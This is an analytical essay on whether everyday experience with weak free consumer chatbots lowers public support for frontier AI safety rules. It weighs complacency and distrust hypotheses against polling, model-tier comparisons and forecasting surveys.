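# How everyday experience with weak consumer AI affects support for AI safety rules

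## The claim that weak products make people complacent

Most people know artificial intelligence (AI) through free products such as chatbots, voice assistants, and the summaries above search results. These products make obvious mistakes, and many perform well below the best AI. The strictest safety rules debated since 2023 concern the best AI, which many voters have never knowingly used. People who follow AI policy disagree about how this affects public opinion. Some expect voters whose chatbots get simple questions wrong to dismiss warnings about dangerous AI, while others expect those voters to want the chatbots' makers regulated.

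### Frontier models, and why many people never meet one

Every AI product runs on a model, the trained program that produces its answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Weak consumer AI means products that ordinary people use and that are much less capable than frontier models.

A person can use AI every day and never touch a frontier model. The most obvious reason is price. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), wrote that 90% or more of ChatGPT users do not pay. The most powerful models are expensive to run. Evans thought advertising might let OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, give those users its newest models, so price may not remain a barrier. People also can't always tell from a product's name how capable its model is. In April 2026 Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's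 voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, though people might expect it to be the smartest version because it talks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just contrasted the free voice mode, which fumbles the simplest questions, with OpenAI's best paid coding model, which works alone for an hour on a programming job.

Some frontier models stay inside the companies that train them. In *GPT-5*, from August 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that by all reports OpenAI had better models in house than the ones it sold, though they were rougher and cost more to run. Even a subscriber to the best model on sale may not notice what it can do. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, a January 2025 TIME essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely, described models that had overtaken human experts on PhD-level science questions. Most people could not see the improvement because they do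 not do graduate-level science.

The lag between public products and the frontier has varied. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, ChatGPT used technology nearly a year old when it appeared in late 2022, whereas after GPT-4 in 2023 companies released new models almost as soon as they had trained them. So for a time the gap depended less on release dates than on who paid, which product they used and what they asked it to do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the distance between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". OpenAI sells AI and so has an interest in saying this, but the voice-mode case suggests that the gap was real.

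### What frontier safety rules ask for

Frontier safety rules are aimed at the most capable models. The best known type is testing before release. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government combine licensing with testing for models above a capability threshold. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* observed that such a threshold could leave weaker systems out altogether.

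Outside audits are a second type. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) endorsed independent audits before companies release new systems. (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans.) An incident-reporting rule would require a developer to tell a public authority when, for example, one of its models had helped someone break into a hospital's computers. Shutdown powers came up at the 2023 hearing, where Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke a developer's licence, and Altman agreed (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

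The bluntest safety rule is a pause in development. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a group of AI experts called on companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI did not stop, but its *Built for broad benefit* later accepted the general idea that the world should be able to slow frontier development when needed.

Few polls cover safety rules for advanced AI. Most measure whether people want more or less AI regulation in general, without naming a particular risk or model. Support for general regulation can differ from support for these safety rules. In 2025, OpenAI recommended minimal extra burdens on almost all uses of present-day AI, but close work with governments in case superintelligence arrives fast. A parent might instead want chatbots out of schools and have no view on how a laboratory tests its next model.

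### The five links

The complacency hypothesis is the claim that unimpressive AI products make people think AI is not dangerous, which lowers their support for frontier safety rules. It holds only if five things happen in a row.

1. A person uses a weak AI product.
2. The person concludes that AI in general is weak.
3. The person concludes that AI is therefore not dangerous.
4. The person sees less need for rules.
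5. Officials feel less pressure from the public, or reach the same conclusion themselves.

Some people drop out at each step of this chain of beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people go from each step to the next. Of 100 people who use a weak product, 70 would decide that AI is weak, 49 that it is harmless, and 34 that it needs fewer rules. Researchers who compared product use directly with opinions on regulation would find a modest relationship, even though each step was fairly strong. If the people who dropped out came to favour rules more, the relationship could disappear or reverse.

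Complacency among officials, however, can weaken safety rules without most of the steps in the chain. If a legislator uses a free chatbot at home, finds it silly and loses interest in a testing bill, that is enough to cause the harm the hypothesis predicts, and it would not show up in polls of the public.

### Where the argument comes from

The worry grew out of a hopeful argument that releasing AI products while they were weak would let society learn from harmless versions. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI defended releasing a series of gradually stronger systems because this gives people and policymakers time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, and put regulation in place. Altman (2023) made the same case to Congress in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, saying that people and institutions "need time to update and adjust" and that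 firsthand experience with the tools had already brought more of them into the conversation. ITPro Today's *OpenAI CEO's AI Regulation Recommendations* quotes Altman as saying that the public should use the systems while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect".

The plan works only if people who use a weak system expect stronger ones to follow. Lovely's essay gave reasons to doubt that they do. In everyday use, chatbots still invented facts and made elementary reasoning errors, such as failing to count the letters in "strawberry". Sceptics gleefully shared these mistakes, and the mistakes made it easy to dismiss rapid progress in specialised work. The top score on a test of repairing real software had risen from 4.4% to about 72% over the preceding year, but many mainstream news sites did not mention the model that achieved it when OpenAI announced it. Lovely feared that policymakers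 and the public would ignore progress they could not see first-hand.

*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in August 2025 by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, applies the point to a single product. It quotes Altman's testimony and agrees that without a run of increasingly impressive releases, the conversation about AI regulation would have been vastly different. It argues that GPT-5 was a refinement whose name led people to expect a leap, and that its poor launch "might have undone much of" the earlier releases' effect. Policymakers would pick up the story that AI progress was slowing, and preparation would seem less urgent. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many advocates of AI safety write, extends the worry to a long slump in progress. It cites the writer Benjamin Todd's expectation that an AI crash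 would make policy change harder for some years because the issue would lose some of its urgency.

Another reason to expect trouble with gradual release is that a first encounter with capable AI happens only once. Someone who typed a question into ChatGPT in 2022 had probably never seen a machine answer like that, and needed no expertise to be surprised. Later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved most on difficult science, mathematics and programming, where lay users have few ways to test them. If this is right, equal gains in capability will change public perception less and less, and opinion that does follow releases will swing between alarm and calm depending on how good each release is.

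Altman and those worried about complacency disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Altman compared people who have used ChatGPT with people who have used no AI, while Lovely compared people who know a mediocre product with people who know what the best models can do. Someone could easily be more alert to AI than in 2021 and still be much too calm about the most advanced models. These writers inferred public opinion from product errors, headlines and talk in policy circles rather than measuring it, and Transformer's claim about policymakers was a forecast.

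If weak products lower concern, capability demonstrations should raise it. A capability demonstration is any event, product, test result or staged display that shows people AI can do more than they thought. Lovely reported a common view in the AI world, among both supporters and opponents of regulation, that the US federal government would not impose safeguards without a "warning shot". A warning shot could be a disaster or a credible demonstration of a dangerous ability in which nobody gets hurt.

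### The distrust hypothesis

The same Senate hearing included a counterexample, in which Senator Amy Klobuchar treated a ChatGPT error as a reason for Congress to act. Her office had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where voters should go instead. The draft sent them to "1234 Elm Street", a fake address. Klobuchar said that elections were coming and Congress would "have to do something soon".

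According to the distrust hypothesis, unreliable AI products make people distrust AI and its makers, and so raise support for rules. As in the complacency claim, people who use a poor product come to think poorly of it, but they don't conclude that AI is not dangerous because it is weak. For some purposes, a product is dangerous because it works badly, as faulty brakes are.

Some economists argue that distrust increases demand for regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that countries with lower trust tend to have more government regulation, and it presented a model in which distrust creates public demand for regulation. The model implies that people in low-trust countries ask for more state intervention even though they know officials are corrupt. In a summary of the paper, Aghion and colleagues wrote that the pattern also holds for trust in corporations,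 which is the kind of trust a bad chatbot would damage. However, the evidence is a correlation across countries, over things like labour markets and court procedure, and in the model regulation also discourages trust, so causation runs both ways. The paper makes the distrust hypothesis more credible, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's wrong answer about a polling place has the same effect as a lifetime of being unable to rely on strangers.

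A harder problem for the distrust hypothesis is that distrust may not increase support for every kind of AI rule. Klobuchar's example is a reason to regulate election misinformation, but a law that required tests only for models above a high capability threshold might not cover the product that produced the fake address. Distrust could therefore increase support for general AI regulation without increasing support for frontier safety rules. It could even reduce support for frontier rules if voters come to see talk of superhuman AI as more company hype. But some people with a low opinion of current AI do support strict frontier rules. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, told the same hearing that AI systems were "not reliable", backed a new agency to oversee them, and had already signed the call for a six-month pause. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* disputes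 the industry's claims that AGI is close and inevitable, but still argues that people need to contest the course AI is on.

Both reactions may well exist in the same population. According to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025), critics and everyday users believed either that AI progress had stalled or that AI was a plagiarizing machine "spewing useless slop". Believing that progress has stalled gives people a reason to relax, while anger about slop gives them a reason to want a law, though perhaps one about copyright rather than safety.

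### Support, salience and political will

A hypothetical Ohio voter, Denise, strongly agrees when a pollster asks whether the government should require safety tests before companies release the most powerful AI models. If asked an hour earlier what the government should deal with, Denise would have named rent, hospital bills and the state of the roads, but not AI. In November, Denise votes for a candidate who opposes the testing bill and promises to cut property tax.

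Denise's *support* for the rule is high, but its *salience*, meaning how high the issue ranks among a person's priorities for government, is close to zero. The candidate learns that opposing the bill won't lose votes, and so has little reason to develop *political will*, the readiness to put in effort and make sacrifices to make a rule and enforce it.

A voter who sees a free chatbot get a ferry timetable wrong will probably still tell a pollster that she supports AI safety rules, since saying so takes little effort. But the experience may have removed the chance that she would ever rank AI above an issue such as roads. Complacency could therefore reduce the salience of AI without changing support for rules, and a poll that asked only about support would make the hypothesis look false. It would also be a mistake to infer from 80% support in a poll that any official will act. Officials can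 also act on an issue that hardly any voter ranks highly, if a briefing or a demonstration frightens them enough.

For this reason, no single kind of evidence can test the whole chain. Surveys of use and belief cover its beginning, meaning which products people have tried and their perceived capability, which is what they believe AI can do now or will soon be able to do. Comparisons of users with non-users can extend to opinions about rules, but they carry a selection effect, since early users may have liked technology and disliked regulation before they tried AI. Survey experiments avoid this by randomly assigning respondents different information or tasks and comparing their later answers. They can isolate a single step, such as the one from perceived capability to support, but a shift measured minutes after a video may not last until an election. Media studies help with people who form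 their picture of AI without using it. Repeated polls can detect changes in salience, but it is hard to attribute those changes to a product launch because other events happen at around the same time.

Political will can be judged only by what governments do, and their motives are hard to establish. Mowshowitz agreed that the GPT-5 launch gave Washington the false impression that AI progress had stalled, but argued that the officials who seized on it had chosen their course well before the launch and used the disappointing product as a talking point.

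## What people use and what they conclude about AI's power

The first step in the complacency hypothesis is that a person uses a weak AI product, but about half of American adults don't use chatbots at all. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and found that 49% ever use chatbots and 24% use one daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share of users was 33% in 2024, but Pew worded the question differently that year and asked it only of people who had heard of chatbots.

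Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, against 24% for Google's Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot and 6% for Anthropic's Claude. Searching for information is the most common use (42% of adults, or roughly six in seven chatbot users). Among employed adults, 38% use a chatbot for tasks at work. A quarter of all adults use one for fun and a fifth for medical advice. These results don't list programming separately, though the work tasks will include some of it.

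Search summaries reach more people than chatbots do. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure. About a third own a smart speaker. The first link holds for most Americans if reading a search summary counts as using AI, and for about half if only chatbot conversations count. I would give conversations more weight because someone who skims a summary before clicking a result hasn't tested the AI, while a chatbot user chooses the question and can challenge the answer.

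The share of adults who don't use chatbots rises with age, from 34% of those under 30 to 77% of those 65 and over. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how non-users rated five possible reasons. The most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), followed by worry about personal information (54%), distrust of chatbots' accuracy (45%) and not knowing how to use them (29%). Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

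The accuracy figure matters most here, since it means that about 23% of all adults avoid chatbots largely because they expect wrong answers. Some of them may have learned to expect this by using one. Pew asked whether people "ever use" chatbots, and someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023, caught it inventing a book title and never went back could reasonably say no. Others will have heard about the mistakes from friends or the news. Only the people who tried a chatbot and quit fit the first link of the hypothesis, and they can't be separated from the rest using Pew's question.

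### Which models free and voice users get

Pew asked about brands, but a single brand can include models of very different strength. ChatGPT matters most because of its size, which OpenAI put at 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If Evans was right that at least 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay, roughly a billion people use whatever model OpenAI offers for free.

OpenAI upgraded that model twice in the second half of 2026. On 6 August it made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free accounts, with unlimited text chats and a button that makes the model think for longer, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Luna was the smallest model in its family, as Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) noted, and the only one free accounts could use. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that it still made 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5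 Instant, the model it replaced.

In October, ChatGPT's free plan moved up a generation to GPT-6 Luna. People on Go, a low-cost subscription, also got Luna, while other paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol (News Wire, *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand*, 2026). In late November, Schock (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that the next update had gone to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and that OpenAI had given no date for the free plan or Go.

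| 2026 | Free accounts | Plus and Pro subscribers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| Late November | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 |

So a free user in December 2026 has a recent but small model. It lags the strongest models by only weeks in release date, but the gap in capability is wider. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了*, reported that GPT-6 Luna ranked behind two competitors, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, in overall intelligence. OpenAI offered its strongest GPT-6 model, Astra, only to customers on paid plans and businesses. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. These scores are little help in judging how much worse Luna would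 be at explaining a tax form, where the difference may be small.

Voice has changed more than text. According to its own output, the old voice model that Willison wrote about in April had a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. In July, OpenAI introduced a new voice mode that acknowledges people while they are still speaking (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*). From 9 September, voice could pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the user's plan (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 9 September). The same update moved Go subscribers from the main voice model to a "mini" version, while Plus subscribers kept up to three hours a day of the main one. Further improvements followed two weeks later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways*).

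The voice mode that answered easy questions badly in the spring was therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT could do by the autumn. Anyone who judged AI by that voice mode and then stopped using it would not know this.

### Karpathy's account of the gap

Karpathy's remark about voice mode, in April 2026, was part of a longer explanation of why people disagree so much about what AI can do. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises it. Karpathy described two groups of people who talk past each other, and the explanation for the first group goes roughly like this:

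1. A person tries the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and sees it make silly mistakes.
2. The person keeps that impression after newer models have replaced the one that made the mistakes.
3. Even at the time, the free product was weaker than the best one on sale.
4. Paying for the best model would not necessarily change the person's mind, because the largest recent gains are in programming, mathematics and research, and most people ask about other things.

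The second group pays for the best models and uses them for technical work, such as finding security holes. These people take AI's power and its risks much more seriously.

Companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which helps explain the fourth step. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result automatically. A computer can test a program or check a mathematical answer, but there is no comparable check for a condolence letter or advice about a difficult sister. Karpathy also said that technical abilities are worth more to business customers, so companies assign more staff to them.

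Karpathy was one expert interpreting an argument on social media, and he didn't measure how many people belong to either group. Parts of his account are also out of date, because the free model is now a current one and daily users get each new default automatically. Old impressions should therefore persist mostly among people who tried a chatbot and gave up, some of whom Pew would count as non-users.

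The fourth step has held up better. Searching for information was the most common use in Pew's survey, and newer models aren't always visibly better at it. According to Schock's summary of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 invented things much less often than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had previously reported factual errors. The two had similar error rates on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT to look things up might well not notice the upgrade.

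### The best models also fail easy questions

Someone who got an absurd answer wasn't necessarily using an old or cheap model, though Karpathy's account might suggest so. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, and even the strongest models got some wrong.

The researchers, who work at Google, started from viral social-media posts about basic AI errors and wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and startling when a leading model failed it. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The final exam has 544 questions, grouped in sets of four close variants.

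On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under a stricter standard, which required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

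These numbers overstate how often a strong model fails in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected for difficult questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. But the exam does show that a person using one of the best models can still see it miscount some mugs.

Consistency varies widely between models, though. Kelly and colleagues charted twelve models, from small, fast ones to frontier models. Given several chances, all twelve could solve nearly every family at least once (98.5% to 100%), but their scores under the strict standard ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Two people could ask different products the same easy question, which both products are able to answer, and form opposite opinions.

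Other tests suggest that failures on text are disappearing faster than failures on images. SimpleBench consists of over 200 multiple-choice trick questions about everyday situations, on which nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. The site's makers have now struck out their claim that these people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, is much harder for models, whose accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models had failed the same 16% of the items in each of three runs.

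With a better free model, people would therefore see fewer silly mistakes, but they would still see some. If OpenAI gave everyone Astra, some users would still post pictures of it miscounting things.

### From a few answers to a view of AI

Someone who concludes from a bad answer that AI is weak assumes that the answer was typical of the product and that the product is typical of AI. If they go on to dismiss warnings about the future, they also assume that AI won't improve much. Any one of these assumptions could be wrong even if the others are right.

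Most people who use even a very good chatbot for long enough will have an example of it getting an easy question wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 97% of a certain kind of easy question, and its errors are independent of one another. Someone who asks 20 such questions has a 46% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.97²⁰). After 50 questions, the chance is 78%.

What people should conclude from a chatbot's stupid mistake depends on how often strong systems make such mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak model miscounts mugs 20% of the time and a strong one 4% of the time. A user who started with even odds should, after one miscount, think the model is five times as likely to be weak as strong. But a user who judges the chatbot as they would a person might assume that anything able to do research mathematics would miscount mugs perhaps one time in a thousand. The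 same mistake would then make the model seem 200 times as likely to be weak as strong. The user is reasoning correctly from a false assumption, that AI's abilities go together the way people's do. Researchers call the uneven pattern of AI's abilities the "jagged frontier".

Many people probably generalize easily from one product to AI as a whole, since chatbots are what they think of when they hear "AI". When Pew asked respondents which technology came to mind first, about three in ten said chatbots or named a particular one, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). This is consistent with people judging AI by chatbots but doesn't show that they do, because naming the first technology that comes to mind isn't the same as stating a belief about what AI can do.

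The assumption that users come away unimpressed also has a problem, because most of them find chatbots helpful. In Pew's survey, 30% of all adults said that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. As a share of users, that is about six in ten against one in ten. Answers about how informed chatbots keep people were similar. If the second link of the complacency hypothesis requires people to try chatbots and find them useless, it fails for most users, though they may still think of chatbots as handy tools with no bearing on whether AI could become dangerous.

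### Does the public underestimate AI?

The best available comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) and members of the public about the future of AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round of questions asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

Two of the questions used a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours.

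| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year an AI first reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was only slightly below the experts', but its date for the eight-hour mark was seven years later than theirs and nine years later than the superforecasters'. Every group expected progress to slow, and the public expected it almost to stop, which is hard to reconcile with its forecast for 2026. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 by the end of that year means doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, a decade before the public's median date. The experts' answers have a milder version of this problem, since their 2026 figure implies eight hours in the second half of 2027 rather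 than 2030.

The two medians come from separate questions, so there may have been no respondent who held both views. Many people may also have answered the first question by adding to the current record, if they knew it, and had nothing similar to guide them on the second. If so, the closeness of their 2026 answers to the experts' is weak evidence of what they believed before the survey.

Both the public and experts underestimated AI, so expert forecasts are an imperfect standard for judging the public's. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left.

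The panel's answers to a broader question fit the same pattern. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The public's average expected level was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. Over the preceding nine months, the average had risen by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but only 0.07 among the public. Whatever raised the other two groups' expectations had mostly not reached the public, or had not impressed them.

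Other poll results suggest that the public doesn't think AI is weak. Pew found that 63% of adults believed AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, which people would not say if they thought progress had stopped. Polling by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, found that more people expect AI to do most work in general than expect it to do their own job. People seem to doubt AI most where they know the work best. A nurse who has seen a chatbot get a dosage wrong may doubt that it could run a ward but still assume that it could replace accountants. If bad experiences lowered people's opinion of AI equally for all work, the gap between the two expectations should be smaller. However, wishful thinking about their own jobs could produce the same gap, whatever people's experience with chatbots.

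The public probably underestimates how fast AI will improve more than it underestimates what AI can do now. None of this evidence links the error to weak products. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and their forecasts count equally in a public median. Few people without programming experience can picture an eight-hour software task, whichever chatbot they use. Some people may simply expect the future to look like the present, as people often do.

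To separate these explanations, researchers would need a survey that records which model each person used, when and for what, and what that person believes the best existing AI can do. Pew recorded brands and purposes but not models, and the forecasting panel's published comparison groups people by expertise, not by the products they use. Asking people to name their model might not work, because many wouldn't know. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), after an autumn update some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra in a default setting where others saw GPT-6.1 Sol. Researchers would probably need respondents' permission to read the model from their accounts. They would also need to ask separately about the respondent's own chatbot and about the best AI anywhere, since someone can be right that a free chatbot is mediocre but wrong to think that nothing better exists.

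## Do people who use AI more want less regulation?

Pollsters seldom record which model a person uses, but some record how often the person uses AI and compare that with their views on regulation. The complacency hypothesis predicts that users will want less regulation than non-users, while the distrust hypothesis predicts that they will want more. These polls cover general AI regulation, so they are only indirect evidence about support for frontier safety rules.

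The most detailed figures are in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It covers two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. The center asked people how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Light users were those who answered "once or twice" or "a few times", and heavy users those who answered "many times" or "almost every day". The center also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

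| AI use in the past month | Spring: too little | Spring: about right | Spring: too much | Summer: too little | Summer: about right | Summer: too much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 18% | 14% | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light | 70% | 21% | 8% | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy | 60% | 34% | 5% | 63% | 29% | 6% |

In both surveys, heavy users were the least likely to say that the government had done too little, though a clear majority of them still said so. They were also the least likely to say that it had done too much. In the summer, 6% of heavy users gave that answer, compared with 13% of non-users. Heavy users more often chose "about the right amount".

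Whether heavy users want less regulation therefore depends on how one scores the answers. Subtracting the share who say there is "too much" regulation from the share who say there is "too little" gives 58 points for non-users in the summer, 62 for light users and 57 for heavy users. In the spring, heavy users scored slightly higher than non-users, at 55 to 53. Non-users are more likely to choose both "too much" and "too little", while heavy users are more often content with current regulation.

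The complacency hypothesis describes heavy users who say the government has done about the right amount because they think AI is harmless. Other heavy users might give the same answer because they think AI is dangerous but believe officials are managing the worst risks, or because they have no idea what the government has done and the middle answer sounds safe.

The non-users who said "too much" are harder to explain, since non-users are the most pessimistic group about AI. The May 2026 edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a similarly puzzling result. Of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 12% said the government had regulated it too much, compared with 4% of those who expected a very positive impact. Some of the pessimists may distrust government as much as they distrust AI. Others may have thought the question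 was about how involved the government is with AI in general.

### What would happen if everyone used AI heavily

Even if heavy use itself caused the whole difference, it could not do much to overall support. In the summer about 21% of adults were non-users, 45% were light users and 34% were heavy users. Weighting each group's answer by its share gives back the figure for the whole public:

0.21 × 71 + 0.45 × 70 + 0.34 × 63 = 67.8

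Annenberg reported that 68% of respondents favoured more regulation. If every non-user and light user came to answer as heavy users do now, the total would fall to 63%, which would still outnumber all other answers combined by nearly two to one. If everyone gave up AI and answered as non-users do, the total would rise to 71%.

Party matters much more than AI use. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points.

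Five points could still matter to a legislator in a close vote, and the calculation covers only support, not salience.

### Whether the gap could be chance

The seven-point gap between light and heavy users in the summer is about as large as sampling error alone could produce. The sample had 583 light users and 483 heavy users, but Annenberg weighted the answers to match the US population, which makes estimates less precise. The design effect, which measures this loss of precision, was 1.67 in the summer, so the results for the two groups were about as precise as those from simple random samples of about 350 light users and 290 heavy users.

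1. The effective sizes are 583 / 1.67 = 349 light users and 483 / 1.67 = 289 heavy users.
2. The variance of each percentage is p(1 − p)/n. For light users it is 0.70 × 0.30 / 349 = 0.00060, and for heavy users 0.63 × 0.37 / 289 = 0.00081.
3. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two, or about 3.75 points.
4. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7.4 points.

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from roughly zero to 14 points. The same calculation for the spring, with 585 light users, 546 heavy users and a design effect of 1.68, gives a margin of 7.2 points around a gap of 10, so the interval is about 3 to 17 points and excludes zero. Both margins are approximate because the design effect is for the full sample and may differ between groups.

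Together, the two surveys suggest a modest gap that was clear in March but not quite clear in July. The estimates are three points apart, and each has a margin of error of more than six points, so the difference between them is not good evidence that the gap had disappeared by July.

The two surveys agree, but they mostly questioned the same people, so the second adds less evidence than a survey of new people would. Of the 1,320 adults in the summer survey, 1,241 had also answered in the spring. If the spring sample happened to include heavy users who were unusually relaxed about AI, most of them were in the summer sample too. The groups of heavier and lighter users did change somewhat, since people's reported frequency of use in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.66, and 1.0 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to others.

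Comparisons with non-users are even weaker, because only 253 non-users responded in the summer and 195 in the spring. Both times, the gap between non-users and heavy users in the share answering "too little" was smaller than the margin of error.

### Users are more hopeful, and still want rules

A second pollster, Navigator Research, found nearly the same thing in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). In its poll, 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more.

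Comparing frequent users with everyone understates the difference, because "everyone" includes the frequent users. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported an earlier Navigator poll in which about half of respondents were frequent users, defined as daily or weekly. If the share was still about half in October, the other half must have averaged around 70% for the total to reach 66%. The gap would then be about eight points, close to Annenberg's despite rather different methods. Navigator's earlier poll recruited registered voters from an opt-in online panel, whereas Annenberg used a probability sample.

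Frequent and infrequent users of AI differ much more in how they feel about it than in their views on regulation. Navigator found that 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who used it rarely or never. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to harm the country over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) adds that this difference remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI did not predict a less negative outlook after the researchers accounted for use.

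People who are optimistic about AI want less regulation. In the spring, 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact said the government had done too little, against 83% of those who expected a very negative one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that a majority called the current level of regulation about right only in the most optimistic group. The 40-point difference by outlook is four times the 10-point difference by use, and may partly explain it. If light and heavy users with the same outlook gave the same answers about regulation, the spring figures imply that heavy users' more optimistic outlook would produce a gap of four or five points, about half of what Annenberg observed. The rest could have another cause or be noise.

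Heavy users' optimism also varies by issue. They were far less likely than non-users to expect harm to education (31% against 49%), but the two groups were almost level on jobs (57% and 58%) and level on privacy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found little difference in opposition to new data centres near people's homes (60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users).

Heavy users' answers about jobs fit poorly with the complacency hypothesis. Someone who had concluded from a clumsy chatbot that AI is too weak to matter would not expect it to hurt employment, yet most heavy users do. However, only 26% of them expected a very negative effect on jobs, compared with 41% of non-users, so heavy use may reduce the worry without removing it.

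Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, also found that many people who use AI regularly still worry about it. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

### Trust and stricter measures

A question about safety rules might show a difference between heavier and lighter AI users that a question about regulation in general does not. Gallup asked a question closer to that when it asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults said yes and 9% preferred faster development.

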